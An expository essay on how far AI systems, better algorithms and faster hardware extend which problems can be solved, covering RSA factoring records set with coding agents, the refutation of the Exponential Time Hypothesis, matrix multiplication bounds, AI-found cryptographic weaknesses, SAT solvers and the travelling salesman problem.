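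This is only an efficiency gap when Astra is compared with a specialist in the right area, but it is probably a solubility gap for any single physicist faced with all 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. Memory explains part of Astra's breadth. It still solved 46 problems without web search, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the research literature. A person could not have started one of the problems without looking up the notation in an earlier paper.

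Generating more tokens did not make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model, generated 25 times as many tokens as Astra and solved 27 problems.

These calculations used known techniques, and none was an important open problem. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once and graded only the final answers. Results are lower on *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where the grading also covered the intermediate parts of each problem. Five models fully solved between 49 and 68 per cent of its problems on deriving published results. Low scores on physics tests also call for some caution. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade such tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* and found that some of the evaluations were broken.

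### Factoring, from 21 digits to 270

Factoring whole numbers allows comparison over a much wider range. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, which has 21 digits, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said finding the factors took him three years of Sundays, which would be about 1,200 hours at eight hours a Sunday. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 59-digit number on a home computer in one second.

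The largest factoring efforts use numbers from a public challenge. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products and offered prizes for factoring them, according to Scientific American. From February 2020 the record was 829 bits (250 digits). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of a 260-digit number, which has 862 bits according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits (270 digits) and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

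Both men used AI coding agents. Lu used his company's Devin, and Weis used Anthropic's Claude. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. The underlying algorithm was still the number field sieve.

The sieve factors a number N by looking for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. For N = 91 this is easy, because 10^2 − 3^2 = 91, so 91 = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a large N, computers first collect a huge number of smaller relations between numbers, a stage called sieving. They then solve an enormous system of equations to find a combination of relations that gives two suitable squares.

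Sieving divides easily between machines, since each can search a different range, but the equations are harder to divide. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program for a related kind of sieve, factored a 155-digit number by sieving on 64 GPUs and doing all the remaining work on one. For the 829-bit record, Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) gives 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the equations, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. The equations would therefore have taken 250 years on a single core, however many machines did the sieving. The whole computation finished in a few months, so the team must have spread the equations over many cores too.

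For large N, the number of steps in the number field sieve is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. The formula leaves out some slowly changing factors, so it is more reliable for comparing two sizes than for predicting an exact amount of computation.

The 896-bit record should take roughly seven times as much work as the 829-bit record. For 829 bits, ln N is 829 × 0.693, or about 574.6, and its cube root is 8.31. The natural logarithm of 574.6 is 6.35, and 6.35^(2/3) is 3.43. Multiplying 1.923 by 8.31 and by 3.43 gives an exponent of about 54.8. The same steps give 56.7 for 896 bits. The exponents differ by 1.9, and e^1.9 is about 6.7.

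| Size of N | Exponent | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 54.84 | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 55.79 | 0.39 |
| 896 bits | 56.74 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 60.14 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 81.02 | 35 billion |

Factoring a 1,024-bit RSA number takes 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes more than a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* also estimates that the work increases about 35 billion times between 896 and 2,048 bits.

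Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the 896-bit computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 GPUs ran at once. The same job would have taken about 18,000 core-years with the 2020 team's software and processors, so one GPU with the new software did the work of about 600 of the older cores. This constant-factor gain came from both better chips and better programming.

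Smaller experiments separate the effects of hardware and software to some extent. Paderborn University ran one program on several chips, and the time to factor a 100-digit number fell from 40 minutes on a small 25-watt board to 51 seconds on an H100, a 47-fold difference. On Stamm-Wilbrandt's home computer, changing the software cut the time to factor the same number from an hour and a half to under eight minutes, although part of that gain came from using all the processor's cores.

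Based on the computing time Eisele reports, factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about 900 GPU-years, so a company with a few thousand GPUs could do it within months. Weis said that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that such attacks have since become even cheaper. A 2,048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years. If hardware improved by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would be 60 years before the budget for the 896-bit record was enough to factor a 2,048-bit number.

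Unaided humans are much further behind. The 829-bit computation took about 1.8 × 10^20 clock cycles. Suppose a person could do the work of one cycle every five seconds, the rate at which Knuth's person with a pencil added ten-digit numbers. At that rate, eight billion people working without sleep would need about 3,500 years. The gap over humans with tools is much smaller, since Lu and Weis were humans with tools. Their agents saved them a large programming job that skilled programmers could presumably have done in the six years when the record went unbroken.

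### How much faster computers could become

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each arithmetic operation, or 240 million times as much. But one operation erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, such chips could become roughly 240,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less energy than this limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

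That much improvement would greatly reduce the energy needed for factoring. A trillion GPU-years at 700 watts per GPU would use about 200 years of the world's electricity. At Landauer's limit, the same computation would use about eight hours' worth. The energy required therefore protects 2,048-bit keys from the number field sieve today, but the laws of physics do not guarantee that it always will.

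Hans Bremermann calculated a much more distant limit in 1962. Quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy imply that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second. An H100 falls short of this by a factor of about 10^34. On a problem that takes 2^n steps, closing that gap would raise the largest solvable n by only 113.

Some searches are too large even for ideal hardware. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. If a computer at room temperature erased one bit at that limit for every encryption key it tried, it could try about 2^181 keys with the Sun's entire output for a year. Many common ciphers have 2^256 possible keys, and trying them all would take that computer more than 10^22 years.

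## How much do better algorithms add?

When solving a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, faster hardware adds only a few variables to the largest problem that can be solved, but a better algorithm can add many more. In 2^40 steps, about a trillion, a 2^n method can handle 40 variables and a 1.3^n method can handle 105. To reach 105 variables with the 2^n method, a reasoner would need 2^65 (about 37 billion billion) times as many steps. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would take 130 years to become that much faster.

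Mathematicians have found methods about as good for 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem that theorists study most. An instance is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways, as in "Ann comes to the party, or Bob stays at home, or Carol comes". The problem is to decide whether some set of choices satisfies every condition. There are 2^n sets of choices, and the methods below avoid trying them all.

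| Method for 3-SAT | Running time | Largest n with 2^40 steps | Largest n with 2^60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every set of choices | 2^n | 40 | 60 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618^n | 57 | 86 |
| Schöning, 1999 | 1.333^n | 96 | 144 |
| Fastest known in 2019 | 1.307^n | 103 | 155 |

The 1985 running time comes from *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), and the 2019 one from *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019). The table leaves out factors that grow more slowly. A better algorithm also gets more out of extra hardware. Going from 2^40 steps to 2^60 adds 20 variables to the largest problem that can be solved by trying every set of choices, and 52 to the largest that can be solved with the 2019 method.

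*Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) explains Schöning's simple method to students as a random walk. The computer starts with a random value for every variable, then repeatedly finds a condition that fails, picks one of its three variables at random and flips it. If it has not found a solution after 3n flips, where n is the number of variables, it starts again. If a solution exists, it must differ from the current values on at least one of the three variables in a failed condition, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to that solution.

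Even with those odds, a walk that starts with h variables wrong succeeds with a probability of roughly (1/2)^h or better. Each variable starts right half the time, which leaves the chance of success unchanged, and wrong half the time, which halves it. The average factor is 3/4 per variable, so a single walk succeeds with a probability of about (3/4)^n, and about (4/3)^n walks should be enough.

For 40 variables, that means about 100,000 walks instead of a trillion sets of choices. The algorithm in the lecture notes repeats the walk many more times to be nearly certain of the answer. This brings the total to about 5 billion flips and reduces the advantage over checking every set to a factor of about 200. With 100 variables, the same calculation gives a factor of more than a trillion.

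### Algorithms against hardware

Improvements like Schöning's are on paper. Several researchers have also measured how much of the progress in real software came from algorithms.

Some of the best records of algorithmic progress are for linear programming, the kind of planning problem that the simplex algorithm solves. Robert Bixby, who wrote one of the leading commercial programs for it, found that between 1988 and 2004 computers became about 1,600 times faster and the algorithms about 3,300 times faster. Together, these gains made solving more than 5 million times faster, so a problem that took two months in 1988 took about one second in 2004.

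Progress later slowed. Thorsten Koch and three colleagues compared solvers from 2001 and 2020 and found that hardware had contributed a factor of 20 to the speed-up. Algorithms contributed a factor of about 9 in linear programming and about 50 in integer programming, the harder version in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many aeroplanes to build. Koch and his colleagues thought these averages understated the gain from algorithms. The new programs solved many instances in seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, and an average speed-up does not properly account for these solubility gaps.

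In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested solvers for SAT, the general version of 3-SAT. They ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. The new solvers on the old computers did at least as well.

These problems are all commercially valuable and attract a lot of effort, so they may not be typical. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm. For instances of size 1,000, only 18 per cent of families had improved faster than hardware. The share rose to 30 per cent at size one million and 43 per cent at size one billion, because better scaling matters more on larger instances. Sherry and Thompson counted steps in the worst case and ignored constant factors,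 so they would have missed most of what Bixby measured.

An AI system that made this sort of progress in weeks could gain a large lead over people, but the lead would last only as long as the method stayed secret, because a published algorithm, unlike a data centre, is free to copy.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Between 1985 and 2019, the base of the exponential for 3-SAT fell from 1.618 to 1.307. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that it could not get arbitrarily close to 1. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some fixed c > 0 for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, covers k-SAT, in which each condition can offer up to k alternatives. Under SETH, the best possible base approaches 2 as k grows.

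Theorists used both as working assumptions, though not all were convinced. In their notes, Vassilevska Williams and Williams give an even stronger relative of SETH at most a 10 per cent chance of being true.

In the last week of October 2026 OpenAI announced that ETH is false and released a proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

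2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The O hides a constant factor that does not depend on n, and log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exponent therefore becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, and the algorithm eventually beats 1.307^n, 1.01^n and every other exponential. It works for k-SAT with any fixed k, so SETH is false too. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, but it still refutes both hypotheses.

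Anthropic reports in its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy would need about 39 hours to produce that many tokens. After the model found the algorithm, staff worked with Claude on the presentation. Theorists had known the question for 27 years, although most probably spent that time using the hypothesis rather than trying to refute it. Two companies' models reached the result independently within days or weeks of each other, which makes a lucky accident unlikely.

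Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. Kintali's abstract, which Cook quotes, lists four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Sparsification is an older technique that replaces one crowded list of conditions with a collection of shorter lists, at least one of which has a solution if the original does. Bounding the occurrences means that no variable appears in more than a fixed number of conditions. Rational interpolation recovers a whole formula, here one polynomial divided by another, from its values at a few points, much as two points determine a straight line.

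Both companies' algorithms count the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether any exist. The count also answers the original question, since a count of zero means there are no solutions. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, which cover satisfiability but also tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

Fortnow cautions that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. One standard translation uses a variable for every pairing of a city with a position in the tour, so 100 cities need at least 10,000 variables. Even if the new algorithm cut the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables, it would need 2^1,000 steps, while the best direct method needs roughly 2^100. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require a far faster method for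 3-SAT than the one OpenAI found.

The refutation also removed support for many other results. For example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had proved that no algorithm can compare two long strings, such as stretches of DNA, much faster than quadratic time unless SETH is false. As Fortnow points out, such conclusions may still be true. But theorists no longer have this reason to believe them, and someone may find a faster way to compare strings.

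### Where the new algorithm starts to win

An algorithm with better scaling becomes the faster one only beyond some instance size, the crossover size. For the new 3-SAT algorithm this depends on the constant that the O hides. Call it C, take all logarithms to base 2, and ignore slower-growing factors. The new algorithm then beats 2^n when

C × log(log n) < √(log n)

If C = 1, the two sides are equal at n = 2^16, or 65,536, because log n is 16, and the logarithm and square root of 16 are both 4. If C = 2, they are equal at n = 2^256, or about 10^77, because log n is 256, and 2 × log 256 = 2 × 8 = 16 = √256. The universe has about 10^80 atoms, so an instance of that size would have about one variable for every thousand atoms.

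Nobody would solve a large instance by trying all 2^n sets of choices, so the fastest method of 2019 is a more relevant comparison.

| Hidden constant C | Faster than 2^n from | Faster than 1.307^n from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 variables | about 10^168 |
| 2 | about 10^77 | about 10^1,140 |
| 10 | about 10^6,200 | about 10^63,000 |

If C = 1 and an instance has a million variables, the new bound is about 2^967,000 steps, while the 2019 method takes about 2^386,000. Neither is feasible, but the older method takes far fewer steps. The new algorithm could be faster at realistic sizes only if C were well below 1.

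Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, gives a much larger figure. He asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's paper, and it told him that the algorithm tries every possibility when there are fewer than 10^(10^25) variables. ChatGPT may have misread the proof. Even if it didn't, this number need not be the true crossover size, because someone proving only what happens as n grows without limit can choose whatever threshold makes the proof easiest. Still, the table gives little reason to hope that a more careful analysis would bring the crossover down to a useful size.

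Recht's complaint is about complexity theory. In 1965 Jack Edmonds called algorithms that avoid listing every possibility "good", but he warned that a rigid definition of the term could hold back methods that work well but do not fit it. Recht thinks theorists forgot the warning and produced thousands of papers with little connection to real computation.

Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the name "galactic algorithm" for a method that nobody will ever use on any data on Earth. The Wikipedia article *Galactic algorithm* describes how some of them become useful anyway. Hardware can become fast enough to run them, as it did for the error-correcting codes that Robert Gallager invented around 1960 and that 5G phones now use, but it will never be fast enough for an instance of 10^77 variables. Someone could also turn the techniques in the proof into a practical method, but it is too early to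 know whether anyone will.

### How much further some algorithms can improve

The refutation of ETH shows that 3-SAT algorithms could improve more than theorists had assumed. Other 2026 results establish how far an algorithm can improve, which also limits how far ahead a cleverer reasoner can get.

Computers multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, whenever they train or run a neural network. The method taught in school takes about n^3 steps for two n-by-n grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 theorists had brought it down to about 2.37. OpenAI's October papers reached 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a further paper, on 24 November, proved that no method can have a lower exponent. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

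For n = 10,000, the school method takes a trillion steps, Strassen's takes about 170 billion, and an n^2.25 method takes one billion if its hidden constant is 1. With a constant of 1,000, the n^2.25 method would only match the school method at this size. With a constant of a million, it would match the school method at n = 100 million, where each grid has ten million billion entries. That size is too large for nearly every purpose, but it is far smaller than 10^77, because a hidden constant raises the break-even size much less when it multiplies the running time than when it multiplies the exponent. The record-setting methods from the decades before 2026 were all galactic, and the new one may be too.

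OpenAI also reduced the number of steps needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in phones, medical scanners and music players. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N steps for N measurements. In October OpenAI lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, a reduction too small to notice. In November it lowered the power to about 1/2 and proved that no method built from the same simple kind of step can do better.

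At a million measurements, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method could save at most a factor of about 4.5 if its constant were as good as the old one's. If the constant were five times worse, the crossover would come at about 33 million measurements. If it were ten times worse, the crossover would come at about 10^30, which is more measurements than any signal has.

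The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the cheapest set of cables that connects a number of towns. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that solves it without randomness, in time proportional to the size of the network. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a huge problem that had been open for decades. The previous method was slower only by a factor that grows with the network but stays below five for any network anyone could build, so the advance, though very important to theorists, makes hardly any difference to people who lay cables.

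The same post describes a limit on another calculation, the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both add up one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Computers can find determinants quickly, but the best methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps for an n-by-n grid. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Theorists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November.

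Anthropic's bound, the stronger of the two, is that computing the permanent takes at least about exp((ln n)^(4/3)) operations, again with a hidden constant. For n = 1,000 and a constant of 1, that is about 500,000 operations, fewer than n^2. The best known method needs about 10^301. So the proof rules out a method that runs in polynomial time for all n, but it leaves room for an enormous improvement at any size that matters in practice.

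Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. He raised it to 96 per cent after the proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

### The algorithms that companies run

AI systems have also found algorithms that improve on older ones on inputs of everyday size, usually by a modest constant factor. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found shorter instruction sequences for sorting very small lists, a step that larger sorting programs repeat many times. The new sequences made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for the shortest lists and under 2 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them.

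AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more general. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it suits scheduling and chip design better than writing a novel.

AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that frees up an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Another of its results made an operation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster and cut the total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method.

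A 0.7 per cent saving is a lot of money for a company that spends billions on computing, but the solubility gap it creates is negligible, because 0.7 per cent more computing raises the largest solvable n for a 2^n problem by only 0.01. The coding agents that moved factoring software onto GPUs in 2026 made a much larger gain with an old algorithm, though better chips account for part of it.

### Weaknesses in encryption that people use

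In cryptography, a better algorithm can save more than 1 per cent at the sizes people actually use. Designers choose keys long enough to defeat the best known attack with some margin, but no longer than necessary, because long keys slow everything down. An attacker with a better algorithm therefore doesn't need an instance with 10^77 variables, and can use it against the fixed-size keys already in use on the internet.

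In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The model did that work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. It covers seven of the ten rounds in which AES-128 scrambles data. According to Human Progress, Anthropic said it was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human attacks. A 1,000-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening a key by about ten bits. Neither attack affected any system in use.

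An attack that works completely is easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack takes a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. An attack that offers only a partial speed-up, like the one on AES, would still take far too long to run, so experts have to check the argument, and a Lean proof helps only if the theorem is stated correctly.

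On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no practical break in the standards but had become somewhat less confident in their long-term security.

Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about separate findings that affect some cryptography already in use. The agencies judged that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the family of methods that includes the new standards.

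British officials confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

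In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a bug fix cannot remove them. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are keeping their methods secret.

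Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected algorithms. They also have not said whether the findings break anything completely or only weaken an assumption (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The most specific public hint is an informal one from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He told people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Prince did not say how bad the problem is for either.

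The size of the gap depends on how long the attack now takes. If the time has fallen from 10^20 years to 10^15, nobody can read anything they could not read before. If it has fallen to a month in a large data centre, the people who know the method can read messages that nobody else can. This would be a gap between them and other people with tools, maintained by secrecy. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that those who know the details are sworn to silence.

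Even a slow attack could expose old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new standards protect only messages sent after people adopt them. According to Whitehouse, about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption.

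## Why are many problems that are hard in theory solved in practice?

Programs routinely solve instances of NP-complete problems that nobody could solve by trying every possibility. They do this by exploiting patterns, which are plentiful in instances that come from computer chips, road maps or living cells. Random encryption keys, by contrast, give an attacker no pattern to exploit.

### Inside a SAT solver

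Computer scientists call the list of conditions in SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, a formula. Most solvers for industrial formulas use a method from the 1990s, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). "Clause" is the technical word for a condition. Suppose the list for a party includes these four:

- Carol or Dan comes.
- If Ann comes, Carol stays at home.
- If Ann and Dan both come, Eve comes.
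- Dan and Eve do not both come.

The solver begins with a guess, perhaps that Bob comes. Bob appears only in other conditions, and nothing follows yet. The solver then guesses that Ann comes. That means Carol must stay at home, so Dan has to come, and with Ann and Dan both there, Eve has to come too. Working out these forced choices is called propagation, and it takes up most of a solver's time. Here it ends in a conflict, because Dan and Eve can't both come.

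The solver now traces the conflict back to its cause. Eve had to come because of Ann and Dan, Dan because of Carol's absence, and Carol was absent because of Ann. The solver therefore adds a new condition to the list, called a learned clause, that Ann stays at home. Bob had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver also drops its guess about him and continues.

Learned clauses prevent a lot of repetition. If a solver without them made guesses about 30 unrelated guests before it came to Ann, it could run into the same dead end once for every combination of those guesses, about a billion times.

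Solvers usually make their next guess about a variable from a recent conflict, which concentrates the search on one difficult part of the formula. They also restart often, discarding all current guesses but keeping the most useful learned clauses, so that they don't spend hours searching under one bad early guess.

### Millions of variables or a few hundred

Chip designers use SAT solvers to check that a faster version of a circuit still gives the same outputs as the original. The designers write a formula that has a solution only if some input makes the two circuits give different outputs. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from circuit verification, software analysis and planning.

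Random formulas are much harder for their size. To make one, a researcher picks three variables at random for each condition and flips a coin to decide which value of each variable would satisfy it. Each condition then rules out one eighth of all sets of choices. With n variables and r conditions per variable, the average number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^(rn)

This average drops below one when r passes 5.19, so formulas with a higher ratio rarely have a solution. In experiments, formulas usually stop having solutions at a lower ratio, about 4.27. The average is still above one there because a few formulas have huge numbers of solutions. Solvers take longest close to this critical ratio, since solutions are plentiful well below it and contradictions turn up sooner well above it.

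In the 1990s James Crawford and Larry Auton found that their solver's work doubled with roughly every 20 variables added at the critical ratio. In 2001 Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen reported that a specialised solver could handle random formulas with 700 variables and no solution, close to the limit of what researchers then thought possible. If the work doubles every 20 variables, a million times as much computing lets a solver handle only about 400 more variables.

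When a CDCL solver finds no solution, it has in effect proved that none exists, using a simple form of logic called resolution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that for random formulas with too many conditions, the shortest such proof is almost always exponentially long, which explains part of the difficulty. Any small group of the conditions has a solution on its own. The contradiction appears only when the solver combines a large share of them, which leaves few short learned clauses that would help.

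Random formulas that do have solutions can be much easier. In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, a method based on the physics of disordered magnets. It found solutions to random formulas with around a million variables just below the critical ratio. Even random formulas have statistical regularities that a good heuristic can use. However, survey propagation cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

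Researchers still do not fully understand why the industrial formulas are so much easier. Singh and colleagues review the main explanations and find none sufficient. The ratio of conditions to variables predicts little about difficulty outside random formulas. Some formulas have a small "backdoor", a set of variables that makes the rest easy once the solver has set them, but industrial formulas often have large backdoors and solvers still solve them quickly. Many industrial formulas also divide into communities, groups of variables with few links between them, but Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that solving formulas with good community structure is still NP-hard in general.

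Singh and colleagues propose an explanation for some circuit formulas. A solver may be able to work through such a formula in chunks and carry forward only a short summary of what it has established so far. Suppose there are k chunks, each summary has at most c clauses, and each clause in a summary depends on at most s clauses of the previous one. Let w measure how tangled each chunk is. A resolution proof then exists with a size of at most about

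n × 3^(w+s) × k × c

If w and s grow only as fast as the logarithm of n, doubling n adds a fixed amount to each of them, so the proof grows polynomially. Singh and colleagues show that this kind of division is possible for formulas that check whether a circuit computes x + y and y + x identically for floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions. The theory is incomplete because it assumes an idealised solver that makes the right choices, and a bad division into chunks can make the summaries exponentially long.

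### Solving the travelling salesman problem exactly

In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities and proved, largely by hand, that no tour was shorter. Concorde, the program used to set the modern records, extends their method.

One method for finding the shortest tour through a set of cities gives every road between two cities a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the road. The numbers at each city must add up to 2, since a tour arrives once and leaves once. The method then looks for the numbers that minimize the total length, counting each road's length multiplied by its number. This is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly, but the result is usually not a tour. For six cities in two distant groups of three, the shortest solution is two separate triangles.

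Any real tour has to cross between the two groups at least twice. Concorde adds this as a new rule, called a cut, and solves the problem again. Each cut removes wrong answers without removing any real tour, so the length of the shortest remaining answer is still a lower bound on the length of every real tour. A heuristic also improves a real tour by exchanging a few roads at a time. When that tour's length equals the lower bound, it must be optimal.

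Sometimes Concorde runs out of useful cuts before the lower bound meets the length of the best tour found so far. It then splits the problem into tours that use a particular road and tours that don't, and repeats the process for each group. It can discard a group once the lower bound for that group exceeds the length of the best tour.

University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the largest instance in the standard test collection, whose "cities" are points on a computer chip. In 2005 and 2006, researchers using Concorde proved that its shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long. The proof took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Small instances are now trivial to solve, and University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that finding the shortest walk between 383 mountain peaks and proving it was the shortest took 0.88 seconds on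 a desktop Mac.

Size is a poor predictor of difficulty. In benchmarks from 1999 on the University of Waterloo site, Concorde solved one instance with 2,392 cities in under two minutes. Another, with 2,103 cities, took about 129 days, even though the researchers had given the program the length of the best tour in advance. University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists an instance of 16,928 points as unsolved, although the best tour found, at 52,850, is only 12 units above the lower bound.

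For nearly every purpose, a difference of 12 units in 50,000 would not matter. The largest well-known instance of the travelling salesman problem has 1,904,711 cities and towns worldwide. According to University of Waterloo records, a tour found in 2020 is at most 0.047 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Between 2003 and 2020, competitors shortened the best known tour by only 0.035 per cent, so a very good tour was already known by 2003, and only the last fraction of a per cent has been hard to gain.

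### What people can do unaided

People are surprisingly good at small travelling salesman problems. In 1996 James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod published experiments in which volunteers drew tours through 10 or 20 points on paper. Such tours are typically about 1 per cent longer than the shortest possible. In 2006 Matthew Dry and colleagues tested people on up to 120 points, and at 120 the tours were about 11 per cent longer than the shortest. The time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, so they cannot have been searching through many alternatives. They seem to see a good overall route, perhaps by following the outer boundary and avoiding lines that cross.

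A person who drew one line a second without sleeping could finish a tour of the 1.9 million cities in 22 days. The tour would be valid, but almost certainly far more than 0.047 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People also rely on seeing the points. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a tour that the researchers proved optimal, for a problem given as a table of 3.4 billion walking times. A person could draw a reasonable tour on a map of the bars, but would need over a century just to read the table at one entry per second.

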